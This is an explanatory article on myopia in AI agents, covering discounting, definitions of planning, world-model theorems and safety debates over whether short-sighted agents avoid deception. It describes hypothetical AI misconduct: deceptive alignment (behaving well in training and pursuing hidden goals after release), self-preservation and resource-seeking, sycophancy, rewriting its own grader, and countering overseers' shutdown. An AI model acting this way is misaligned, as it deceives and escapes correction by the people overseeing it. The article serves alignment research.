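# Myopia in AI agents: what it means to plan, and what agents that do not plan can and cannot do

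## Horizon, discounting and why short sight was thought to be safe

A myopic agent gives no weight to the effects of its actions beyond the near future. Engineers have mostly treated this as a defect, because a robot that considers only its next movement will rarely get across a cluttered room. Since about 2019, some AI safety researchers have also seen it as a possible safeguard. The behaviors they fear most from very capable systems, such as hoarding resources or misleading the people in charge, tend to bring disadvantages at first and benefits only later. A system that gives no weight to those later benefits would seem to have no reason to start. Researchers still dispute whether this reasoning holds and how much useful work such a system could do.

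### Rewards, episodes and the weight of the future

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as a thermostat or a company. Its policy is the rule, stored or computed, that gives its action in each situation. A reward is the number the agent receives after an action, from either the environment or a human judge. Each such exchange is one step, which can take any length of time and may be a twitch of a motor or the writing of a whole report. An episode is a series of steps, such as a single game of chess, over which training adds up the rewards, so nothing that happens afterwards counts towards its score.

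An agent's horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences count in its choice. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. If an action leads to the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, a discounting agent compares its options by the sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

When the discount factor γ is 1, a distant reward counts as much as a near one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much. At γ = 0, the agent picks the action with the largest immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a short-sighted training method, points out that γ = 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step. Between the extremes, horizons and discounting differ, because a horizon excludes all rewards after a fixed step, while discounting gradually reduces the weight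 of later rewards.

The phrase "a discount rate of zero" can confuse newcomers. Writers on AI usually use it to mean γ = 0, which gives the future no weight, whereas economists use it to mean that the future has full weight.

*Agent Design Space* (2023), a section of an AI textbook by computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, arranges agents on a scale by how far ahead they look. At the bottom is the non-planning agent, which does not consider the future when it decides what to do. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead. For example, a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two stages. Poole and Mackworth call an agent greedy or myopic if it looks only one stage ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead some finite number of steps that is not set in advance. An agent travelling to a certain place, for example, may not know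 how many steps the trip will take, but it plans nothing for the time after it arrives. An infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever, as the module that keeps a legged robot upright must, because the robot can always fall over.

On this scale the greedy agent is still a planner, if only just. The second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the same textbook, described one-step look-ahead as the "degenerate case" of a finite horizon. A single machine can also occupy several places at once. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot balances on an infinite horizon, brings someone coffee on an indefinite one and may plan its next few hours on a finite one, so the question whether the robot is myopic has no single answer. (The scale also takes for granted that we know what looking ahead is, and rival definitions of planning disagree about that.)

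### A button and a six-step job

Two small examples show how these numbers affect behaviour. The first comes from *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), by the alignment researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger liken this to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two.

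Suppose the agent weighs the next episode by γ. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10γ and not pressing is worth 0, so the agent presses only if γ is below 0.1. Xu and Hubinger hope the agent will press, because an agent that holds back gives up reward now for the sake of a later episode, and they think deception involves the same sacrifice. By ordinary standards, an agent that presses every time does badly, since it nets −9 in each episode from the second onwards, while an agent that never presses gets 0.

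Unlike in ordinary training, one episode in this set-up can affect the rewards of the next. When a reader objected to this in the comments under the post, the reply was that the difference is deliberate, because an agent's concern for later episodes can't be seen if its actions can't affect them.

A small γ also does not have the same effect as a γ of zero. At γ = 0.05, the −10 shrinks to −0.5 and the agent presses, but if the later loss is greater than 20, the same agent does not press. For any positive γ, a large enough future stake can change the choice, and arguments about powerful AI involve very large stakes. Xu and Hubinger's definition of "time-limited myopic" agents rules this out by requiring a γ of exactly zero.

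The second example concerns useful work. An agent can stop at once and receive +1, or it can take on a job that gives −1 on each of the first five steps and +20 on the sixth, for a total of 15. A planner with a horizon of one step compares −1 with +1 and stops. Lengthening the horizon at first makes the job look worse, with a total of −2 at two steps and −5 at five. A planner with a horizon of six steps counts the +20 as well, so it gets a total of 15 and takes the job. A five-step planner would also finish the job if someone made it take the first step, because the next five steps would then include the +20 and only four rewards of −1.

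With discounting the change is gradual. The first cost counts in full, and the final payment counts for 20γ⁵.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the job to the agent | Choice (stopping is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | stop |
| 0.5 | −1.31 | stop |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | stop |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | work |
| 0.9 | 7.71 | work |
| 1 | 15.00 | work |

The agent starts to prefer the job at a γ of about 0.72. At 0.7 the job already has a positive value, but it is still worth less than the sure +1.

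### The argument from delayed payoff

The case for short sight as a safeguard begins with instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information and cognitive enhancement, and groups them all under power. Self-preservation, for example, helps with nearly every goal an agent might have, because an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue anything.

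Gathering resources takes effort away from the task in hand, and the benefit comes later, when the agent uses them. Deception works the same way. A system whose goal differs from the one its trainers reward can behave well throughout training, which sets back its own goal in every episode, and make up the loss after release, when nobody corrects it any more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a long horizon in its definition of deceptive alignment, the risk that most concerned the researchers. Under that definition, a system pursues a long-horizon goal that people do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The researchers were unsure how likely training is to produce such a goal, and at the time had not observed it happen.

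When γ is zero, the immediate losses from these schemes keep their full weight and the later gains count for nothing, so an agent that chooses by the discounted sum will never adopt one. Xu and Hubinger give the example of an imitator, a system trained to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. An imitator that took its future performance into account might give people very simple plans, because people who follow simple plans are easier to imitate later. A myopic imitator would not, because every such plan would be a worse imitation now.

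The argument removes one motive for misconduct but leaves other risks. It does not rule out misconduct that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot says what the user wants to hear and is rewarded in the same step. Nor does it rule out honest mistakes. Xu and Hubinger imagine an imitator that watches a human buy paperclips, wrongly infers that humans want paperclips above all, and starts converting the universe into them. The argument also assumes that the agent's own reasoning is short-sighted, which Xu and Hubinger call myopic cognition, and they warn that training on immediate rewards may not produce it. Even an agent with a γ of exactly zero has some unusual reasons to act for the future.

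A more cautious version of this argument is still in use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) compares schemers, which want lasting control over the world, with systems that want only to score well. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode would report another copy of itself for a reward, and if the episode allows only a few actions, it has little chance of seizing power within it. It may also misbehave openly, because being caught later would not reduce its current reward. Redwood Research still expects serious danger from such systems, partly because their motives could shift towards longer-term goals during use. It acknowledges that the analysis is speculative.

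### What the same property takes away

Useful work, like deception, often requires an agent to accept a loss now for a reward later, so setting γ to zero removes the incentive for both. In the two examples, if the same γ applies to both steps and episodes, the agent presses the button only when γ is below 0.1 and takes the job only when γ is above about 0.72, so no value makes it do both. Between those values, the agent looks far enough ahead to hold back from the button but not far enough to take the job.

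One way around this problem is to count rewards fully within an episode and ignore everything after it, which is one of several meanings of "myopic". If the job fits inside one episode, such an agent finishes the job and also presses the button. But any scheme that increases its total reward by the end of the episode becomes worthwhile again, and longer jobs need longer episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method has a related drawback: agents that never learn harmful strategies beyond human understanding will also miss excellent strategies beyond it. Redwood Research describes a different problem, in which the system takes on long tasks but attends only to what someone can easily check. Safety research could suffer more than most work because it is hard to check.

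### Blindness, short sight and indifference

Three conditions are often confused: not looking ahead, looking ahead only a short way, and looking ahead but giving no weight to what is foreseen. Poole and Mackworth's thermostat does not look ahead. It turns the heating on when the room is cold, without predicting what the heating will do. The five-step planner looks ahead a short way, and turns down the job because the payment comes after the fifth step. An indifferent agent may foresee the payment but give it zero weight. Farquhar and colleagues describe this last condition when they write that an agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable trick and still not "choose" it, because it does not "care" about later returns.

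All of these agents might press the button, but they respond differently to a gain in ability. With a faster computer, the five-step planner can see a sixth step, so it takes the job. Similarly, a one-step planner would not press the button once its calculations reached the next episode. More computing power makes no difference to an agent that already foresees the −10 and gives it no weight. A limit on foresight is therefore likely to fail as a safeguard as systems improve, whereas indifference could in principle survive, provided that someone can produce it and confirm its presence.

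An agent that never looks ahead can still do well over a long stretch. If it follows a stored table with the entry "keep working" for each of the six steps, it earns the full 15 without predicting anything. A programmer who looked further ahead, or a training process that rewarded whole runs, may have filled in the table. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar observation about language models, which learn to predict one fragment of text at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs.

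## What counts as planning

An agent that follows a stored table with the entry "keep working" finishes the six-step job just as an agent that calculates every step would. Whether it has planned anything depends on the definition, and at least five are in use. Narrowly defined, planning is choosing actions by working out what they would lead to. Wider definitions also include systems that only behave as if they had done so. This could matter because a developer might sell a machine as "non-planning" while a regulator applied a ban on planning agents to the same machine.

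### Search with a world model

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning defines planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. Such a world model is a representation that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. The usual example is a chess program, which generates the legal moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the positions at the end of each line, and plays the move with the best prospects.

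*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, defines a related term, "optimizer", as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition does not require a world model, so it includes the procedure that trains a neural network, which searches for settings that reduce the network's errors. Few people would say that this procedure plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, counts an agent as planning only if it evaluates the plans it considers.

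To apply any of these definitions, someone has to look inside the machine and recognise what is there. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and people use it for learned simulators, video generators and several other things. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give a useful minimum requirement: if an agent uses a model to choose actions, the model must be able to evaluate any action the agent considers, including those it will never take. A video generator that can only continue a clip, and can't take an action as input, doesn't meet this requirement. But Cohen and Hutter also allow that an agent's beliefs about consequences need not sit in a separate component, so failing to find one doesn't show that the agent lacks those beliefs.

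Human planning fits the search definition poorly. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argued that theorists had been too quick to identify planning with a kind of search. Under that definition, he said, a correct plan is guaranteed to reach its goal as long as the planner's beliefs are sound, and human planning doesn't work that way. Much of human planning also consists of sticking to earlier decisions. In *Rational Planning Agency*, the philosopher Michael Bratman describes partial plans that settle some questions about the future in advance and leave the means for later. Someone who decides on Monday to visit her mother on Saturday then looks up trains and turns down conflicting invitations, without comparing all her options for Saturday again each morning. Under a strict search definition, she planned on Monday and mostly followed a stored result for the rest of the week.

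### The spoiled reward

Psychologists can't observe a search directly in a rat's brain, so they test for its effects. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the now-standard procedure, outcome devaluation. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they fed the rats pellets and made them ill afterwards, until the rats avoided the pellets. Finally they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing.

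If a rat presses a lever because it expects a pellet, it should press less once it no longer wants pellets. If the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, the rat should carry on as before. Rats with moderate training did press less. Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing, which psychologists took as a sign that the action had become a habit.

The same contrast exists in machines. A "model-free" learner keeps a score for each action and raises it whenever a reward follows. Making the pellets unpleasant in another room does not change its score for pressing the lever, which falls only after the learner presses again and gets a bad result. A learner with a world model can combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets now cause sickness, and stop before it presses again.

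The test doesn't require looking inside the agent, which makes it attractive for AI systems whose workings nobody understands. But it can fail agents that plan and pass agents that don't. The five-step planner from the six-step job would fail it for any outcome at the sixth step, although it works out the first five. A thermostat can pass without predicting anything, because when its owner turns down the dial, the heating goes off sooner, much as if warmth had lost its value. One objection to counting this as a pass is that the owner has changed the rule that triggers the heating, not the value of the outcome. That distinction is fairly clear with rats, but in a machine that takes its goal as an input, it can be hard to tell which of the two an experimenter has changed.

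### A definition written for regulators

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) defined planning for a different reason. They wanted governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", arguing that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and that testing is unlikely to reveal the deception. They defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon (as the host read it out when Cohen appeared on the Center for AI Policy podcast).

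This moves attention from the machinery to the standard a system uses to rank its plans. Cohen's central example was a reinforcement learning agent trained for distant rewards. He accepted that some systems that fit the definition would be harmless or even magnificent, but said nobody yet knows how to make those. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, but other researchers dispute this exemption.

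The word "designed" could exclude a system that developers built to predict text and later found to rank plans by their long-term results. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, refers instead to systems "capable of" strategic thought and action over extended periods, which would include such a system. "Long" is also hard to define. A chess engine compares lines of play by how well they lead to a win, and forty moves is a long way ahead in chess, but the whole game may be over in minutes. On the podcast, Cohen doubted that anyone could draw a tight boundary. He suggested that regulators work with a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing resources needed to produce them.

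A definition of planning can also miss agents that rely on plans made earlier. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes agents with a slow, deliberate part and a fast, intuitive one. The slow part devises a plan, and developers then retrain the fast part to carry out similar tasks without further planning, so the fast part neither produces nor ranks plans when it acts. One agent can also save the results of its reasoning, and another can use them later, perhaps without knowing where they came from.

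Osogami would rather regulate the number of steps an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T steps in a row once experience has shown that sequences of up to T−1 steps carry very low risk. This avoids the need to define planning. But it relies entirely on past experience to establish safety, which is weak evidence if the danger is agents that behave well until they have an opportunity to misbehave.

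### Work done, or habits learned

Some writers on AI alignment judge planning by its results. They argue that if a system's output reliably brings about a chosen distant outcome, planning must have taken place somewhere, whether in the system, in its training or in its designer's head. By this standard, a system made entirely of rules of thumb would count as a planner if it behaved like one over a reasonable range of situations. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as having beliefs and goals whenever that lets us predict what it will do.

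A definition by results includes Osogami's retrained fast system, and a developer can't avoid it by having the planning done earlier. But it is too broad, because it also includes an acorn, which reliably becomes an oak over several decades through a long series of well-timed steps. Natural selection shaped those steps without foresight, by discarding the failures. Anyone who wants to exclude the acorn has to rely on the word "chosen" and ask who did the choosing, which brings back the questions about goals and expectations that judging by results was supposed to avoid.

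Another view holds that humans have no general planning algorithm, only an assortment of separate habits that together look like one, most of them copied from other people. On this view, a school leaver who compares universities is seldom working out the life each would lead to, and is doing it because that is what people do at that age. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may simply have learned that people order ahead. The argument for this view is that such habits are easier to learn from other people's approval than from results. Approval comes at once, but the cake arrives a week after the order, and a brain that learned only from results would have to connect the two across everything that happened in between.

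If that is right, there is less reason to expect a trained machine to develop one hidden, general-purpose planner. It might learn to plan bit by bit and visibly, as people do. But the evidence is mostly introspection, and where a method came from does not determine what it does. A child who learned long division from a teacher is still dividing. A chess player may have copied the habit of calculating from others and still use it to find a combination that nobody has played before.

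### Five systems compared

A program can already play chess perfectly from a stored table when seven or fewer pieces remain. Programmers computed the table by working backwards. They marked every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, and so on until no more positions could be marked. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, too many to build such a table for the whole game, but we can imagine one that lists the best move for each position.

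The table below applies the five definitions to this imaginary object and to four others, including a network that learned to play by copying the moves of a tree search.

| System | Searches with a world model | Changes course when the outcome is devalued | Designed to rank plans by long-term success | Reliably reaches a distant result | Runs on habits taught by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
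| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stored table of perfect chess moves | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Depth-limited tree search | Yes | Yes, within its depth | Yes, if its depth counts as long | Often | No |
| Network trained on that search's moves | Unknown without looking inside | No | No | Often | Yes, by a program |
| Language model that writes a plan and follows it | Sometimes | Usually | Disputed | Sometimes | Yes |

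For the chess players, devaluation could mean that the owner now wants them to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. If someone reverses the scores in the tree search, it searches for losing lines instead. The stored table still gives winning moves. So does the network, because its only input is the board, which doesn't show that the goal has changed. This would be true even if the network had learned to search internally, because training would have fixed the goal of that search.

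The language model is the hardest to classify. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained one to play Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. They describe its behavior as three policies, for deciding whether to make a new plan, writing the plan and choosing the next action, but a single network does all three. At each step, it either writes a new plan in ordinary language before naming its action or continues with the old one. Ideally it would make a new plan only when the expected gain in future reward outweighed the drawbacks of planning. The model never calculates that gain. Reinforcement learning only trains it to act roughly as if it had, so its decision to plan is itself something like a habit.

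There is good evidence that the written plan guides what the model does. After reinforcement learning, the model could follow plans that people wrote for it, and this let it achieve things it had not managed alone, including collecting diamonds, the last achievement in the game. Models that had only copied examples could not be steered this way. Still, a model can write a single plan without comparing it with any other, in which case it has not searched, at least not in the text it writes. It may also respond late to devaluation. If diamonds lost their value just after it had written a plan to get them, it might keep digging until it next decided to plan.

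Cohen's view of current chatbots explains the "disputed" entry in the fourth column. He told the podcast that they are technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones, and that their strength comes from imitating human text.

The thermostat and the perfect chess table are classified the same way in every column. They differ in how much work went into making them. A simple rule is enough to keep a room warm, whereas filling in the chess table would require following every line of play to its end. Both count as planning only under the definition based on results, which doesn't measure how much planning took place.

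### What an agent's choices reveal

The stored table makes exactly the moves that a perfect, exhaustive search would make, so two players can behave identically in a single game while computing their moves differently. It is less clear whether this is possible for agents that pursue many different goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a limit on how much intelligent behavior is possible without such a representation.

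Their theorem concerns an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. It chooses each action based on its goal and the history so far, without randomness. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal specifies whether the agent must meet it now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

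The agent must also be competent. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. How the agent works inside and how it was trained make no difference.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, and for n greater than 1 the estimate satisfies

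|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Such estimates for every state and action form a world model, because anyone who has them can simulate the results of any series of actions.

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the robot's behavior. The observer sets a goal that the robot can achieve by pressing one of two buttons and then pushing the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most six times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than six times. The chance of more than six openings is about 65%, so a fully competent robot presses red. When the observer raises the limit from six to seven, the chance of exceeding it drops to about 38%, and the robot presses green. From this switch, the observer can infer that the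 door opens roughly seven times in ten.

The bound shrinks as n grows because more trials give a more precise estimate. When P is 0.5 and the agent is flawless, the estimate is within 0.10 of the true probability at depth 51 and within 0.05 at depth 201. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.14. For rare events, the bound is large relative to the probability. When P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even an agent that is flawless at that depth may have a poor estimate of how likely rare accidents are.

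Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke their assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

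The result is different for myopic agents, which here means agents that are competent only at goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any useful bound on the probabilities from such an agent's choices. For example, if a robot always tries a door's handle before pushing with its shoulder, we learn only that the handle is at least as likely to open the door. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 9% and 8%. So an agent that is good only at immediate results need not have a world model, though the theorem does not rule one out.

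Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. Random agents need such a condition because, in the door example, a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons and then pushed the door as required would win half of its bets whatever the true figure. That is at least half as good as the best possible robot, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a similar result for partly hidden environments that an experimenter can restart.

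### Whether the stored table escapes

The theorem does not apply to the chess table. The table serves a single goal, so it cannot be offered a series of bets. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true in chess because captured pieces never return to the board.

A larger table for the robot and its door could have a row for every combination of history and goal, with the best action written in each. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any mapping from histories and goals to actions, so this table is an agent by their definition. An observer could look up the rows for the two buttons, find where the action switches from red to green, and work out the 70% from that. The table therefore contains a world model, in the sense that the information can be recovered from it. It would also pass the devaluation test, because a changed goal leads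 to a different row. But in use it never predicts an outcome or compares two actions.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The theorem links broad competence to information about the world, not to search, so it does not prove that general agents plan.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so the table would soon be too large to store. A system of realistic size that handles so many goals has to compute most of its answers when they are needed, and the obvious way to do that is to search with a world model. This is plausible, but it is an argument about engineering and not part of the proof. The proof needs only about n goals to recover a single probability, so in a small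 enough world a modest table could hold the whole model.

The bigger table also shows why not planning doesn't by itself make an agent safe. If someone computed the entries to maximise a reward over ten years, and gathering resources early helps with that, the table contains the moves that gather resources. It will make them as reliably as a planner would, without representing the reason for them. But the table cannot adapt to situations its maker never considered. If its overseers invent such a way to switch it off, it has no row for that, whereas an agent that searches could work out a countermove.

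## What counts as myopia

Writers on AI safety have called agents myopic because of how they are trained, what they can foresee, or what they want. In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published a forum post whose title indicated that it would define the word. A reader complained that the post never did so and was more confusing at the end than at the start. About five months later, Demski replied that he had been using "myopia" for a cluster of related ideas and thought any definition, including his own attempts in the post, was too hasty.

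The distinction between kinds of short sight matters because they don't always occur together. The safety argument depends on short-sighted reasoning or goals, but short-sighted training is the easiest kind for developers to arrange.

### Five things that can be short-sighted

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) proposed that some simple kind of myopic agent could do very powerful work without ever having a reason to deceive anyone. A forum writer called TekhneMakre replied that the word "myopia" covered several properties, and separated five of them. This is the most useful division.

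| What is short-sighted | What this means |
|---|---|
| Training signal | Training never directly rewards the system for giving up reward now to gain more in a later episode |
| Objective | Nobody has to understand distant consequences to work out the system's score |
| Behavior | The system does not reliably bring about chosen distant outcomes |
| Reasoning | The system does not use an understanding of distant consequences when it decides |
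| Values | The system does not pursue any particular distant outcome |

Each of these can hold without the next. If a system learns to copy an expert planner one move at a time, its training signal is short-sighted because trainers score each move immediately. Its objective is not short-sighted, because the right answer is whatever the planner would do, and working that out takes foresight. If trainers instead score a network only on whether it repeats the entry "keep working" from a stored table, the objective is as short-sighted as it could be, since checking an answer means comparing two phrases. The network will still finish the six-step job.

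An agent that foresees the −10 and still presses the button behaves short-sightedly, even though it reasons about the next episode. The five-step planner needs only a faster computer to take the six-step job, so it must already value outcomes further ahead than it can plan.

TekhneMakre accepted that such combinations are possible but thought most of the useful ones were unnatural. TekhneMakre argued that a system whose objective or behavior reaches far into the future will by default reason about the future. Such a system will then by default pursue some distant outcomes, which makes it almost certain to deceive. Hubinger agreed that a competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning completely. He also agreed that this might by default lead the agent to value distant outcomes, but not that it had to. TekhneMakre answered that what happens by default is a large part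 of what "natural" means.

John Wentworth, another participant, suggested that the two sides might be using "myopia" to describe different things. He read the critics as treating it as a property of problems. On that reading, designing a bridge to stand for a century is a non-myopic problem regardless of who solves it or how they think about it. Hubinger was describing the solver's goal, so he could agree that the problem was non-myopic and still call the solver myopic.

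### Using some channels and leaving others alone

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) treats short-sightedness about time as one case of partial agency. A full agent would use every channel through which it can improve its score, while a partial agent uses some and ignores the rest. We expect anyone who forms beliefs to be partial in this way. For example, a forecaster could make a forecast match the weather by changing the forecast or, with enough power, the weather, but we want them to change only the forecast.

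An agent's choices can affect later outcomes through its reputation as well as through their direct effects on the world. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. In a single round, a driver takes the other's behavior as given and responds to it. Over many rounds, a driver known for going straight can make the others swerve. If training credits each choice only with the result of its own round, it gives no credit for building that reputation.

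Demski argued that ordinary training on examples produces a similar restraint. Suppose a network answers two questions, and a slightly worse answer to the first would make the second much easier. Training adjusts the parts of the network that produce each answer according to that answer's own score. It weakens the parts that worsened the first answer and strengthens whichever parts answer the second question, including parts that did nothing to make it easier, which Demski compared to parasites. Sacrificing the first answer to help with the second should therefore tend to die out, although it could survive if the same parts produced both answers. Reinforcement learning removes this obstacle within an episode because it credits earlier actions for later rewards.

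A system can be short-sighted in time without leaving channels alone. One reader of the post imagined a system that cares only about the current question but finds a flaw in the program that marks its answer. It could output a string that takes over the computer and rewrites the record of the correct answer. Hubinger doubted that training would produce such a goal, because a system would need a detailed model of its own computer to represent it. Demski agreed with the reader that the two notions are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition. Self-fulfilling forecasts raise the same difficulty. If a widely trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, the announcement may cause the failure. A forecaster that cares only about today's accuracy could still prefer that forecast because announcing it would make it true.

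The post that drew the complaint about definitions did contain a formal proposal. Demski let fₙ(i) stand for the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward, and suggested calling the agent myopic if no single set of weights describes all its decisions. An agent with γ = 0 qualifies, because its first decision gives weight only to the first reward and its second only to the second. If we ignore the overall scale of the weights, an agent with a steady γ of 0.05 does not qualify, because all its decisions give any two future rewards the same relative weight. Yet this is the agent that presses the button, so the proposal measures whether an agent's decisions are consistent with each other rather than how far ahead the agent looks. Demski also pointed out that the proposal doesn't rule out choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts.

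### What makes training myopic

Even for training alone, Hubinger once listed three conflicting definitions:

- The discount factor is zero.
- The discount factor is zero and, in the long run, training favors choices that count only what they themselves would cause. Such an agent would not cooperate with its own past self in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because nothing it does now can change what the past self did.
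- No human looks at the system's output when scoring it.

The condition about human readers looks odd beside the others, but it fits an arrangement that interested Hubinger. A person writes an answer without seeing the machine's, and a program measures how far apart the two are. Because nobody reads the machine's answer, the machine gains nothing by trying to influence a reader. But a critic pointed out that the condition would make most game-playing systems myopic, since a program keeps their score, and Hubinger conceded the point. Some methods for learning from recordings of experts also meet this condition but train over many steps, so they fail the zero-discount-factor test.

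Some agents trained with a discount factor (γ) of zero are only arguably myopic. Suppose an agent sends an email whose quality will be clear only when the reply arrives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a trainer can score the sending as 0 and reward the agent when a good reply comes in, and the algorithm will pass some of the credit back. At γ = 0 no credit passes back, so the trainer must either judge the email when the agent sends it or wait for the reply and then score the sending. In the second option, which one critic called "semi-myopia", γ stays at zero but actual results decide the score. People who want to keep actual results out of the score would not call this myopic, but people who only want to spare the agent the work of connecting rewards to earlier actions would.

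Whether training counts as myopic also depends on the period considered. In the training method called debate, two systems exchange several arguments before a judge names a winner. Early arguments get credit for a later victory, so training is far-sighted within the debate. But nothing that happens in the world after the debate affects the score, so training is myopic about that later period.

### Why a zero discount factor settles little

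The discount factor limits how far ahead the training algorithm counts reward, but the immediate reward can itself reflect any amount of foresight. Let s be the agent's situation and a an action. Q*(s,a) is the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a and then chooses as well as possible from then on. It is an exact version of a value estimate, which is a single number for all the reward expected after a given point.

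Now suppose that a trainer pays the agent this number immediately:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a)

An agent with γ = 0 picks the action with the largest immediate reward. When that reward is Q*, it picks the action with the largest Q*, as an optimal far-sighted agent does. At the start of the six-step job, with later rewards counted in full, Q* is 15 for working and 1 for stopping, so the short-sighted agent that previously stopped now starts work.

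The conversion also runs the other way. Let M(s,a) be any score that an overseer gives an action on the spot, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define an ordinary reward by subtracting γ times the best score available next:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ that the agent could take in s′. A far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the best value available next. The added term cancels the subtracted one and leaves M(s,a), so the far-sighted agent ranks its actions exactly as the overseer did.

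If the agent in the six-step job can also stop at any later step for the same +1, its best option after one step of work is to continue. Continuing is worth 16, because four losses of 1 remain before the reward of 20. If the overseer's scores equal Q* and γ is 1, the converted reward for the first step of work is 15 − 16 = −1, which is the original reward. Stopping ends the episode, so there is nothing to subtract and its reward stays at 1.

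The scores don't have to be sensible for this to work. Suppose a cautious overseer gives 3 for starting the job and 5 for stopping, but would give 8 for carrying on once the agent had started. The converted reward for starting is 3 − 8 = −5. A far-sighted agent adds the 8 that comes next, which makes starting worth 3 in total, so it stops, because stopping is worth 5.

A critic of myopic training used these conversions to argue that the training does not inherently prevent dangerous long-term behavior. Under the first conversion, an agent has to estimate Q* to predict its score, which may well require working out long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues build their training method on the same possibility. They optimize each action over a short horizon but use an approval score that takes the longer term into account.

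The argument has limits. The second conversion works for any scores, including random ones, and nobody would infer that an agent following random scores seeks power. Its reward must also be able to depend on the action as well as the state of the world, because otherwise some approval scores have no equivalent. Both conversions assume that the agent can't interfere with the scoring. If a terminal lets the agent add 1,000 points to its score, a far-sighted agent has a reason to travel there, while an agent with γ = 0 has a reason to use the terminal only if it is already at it.

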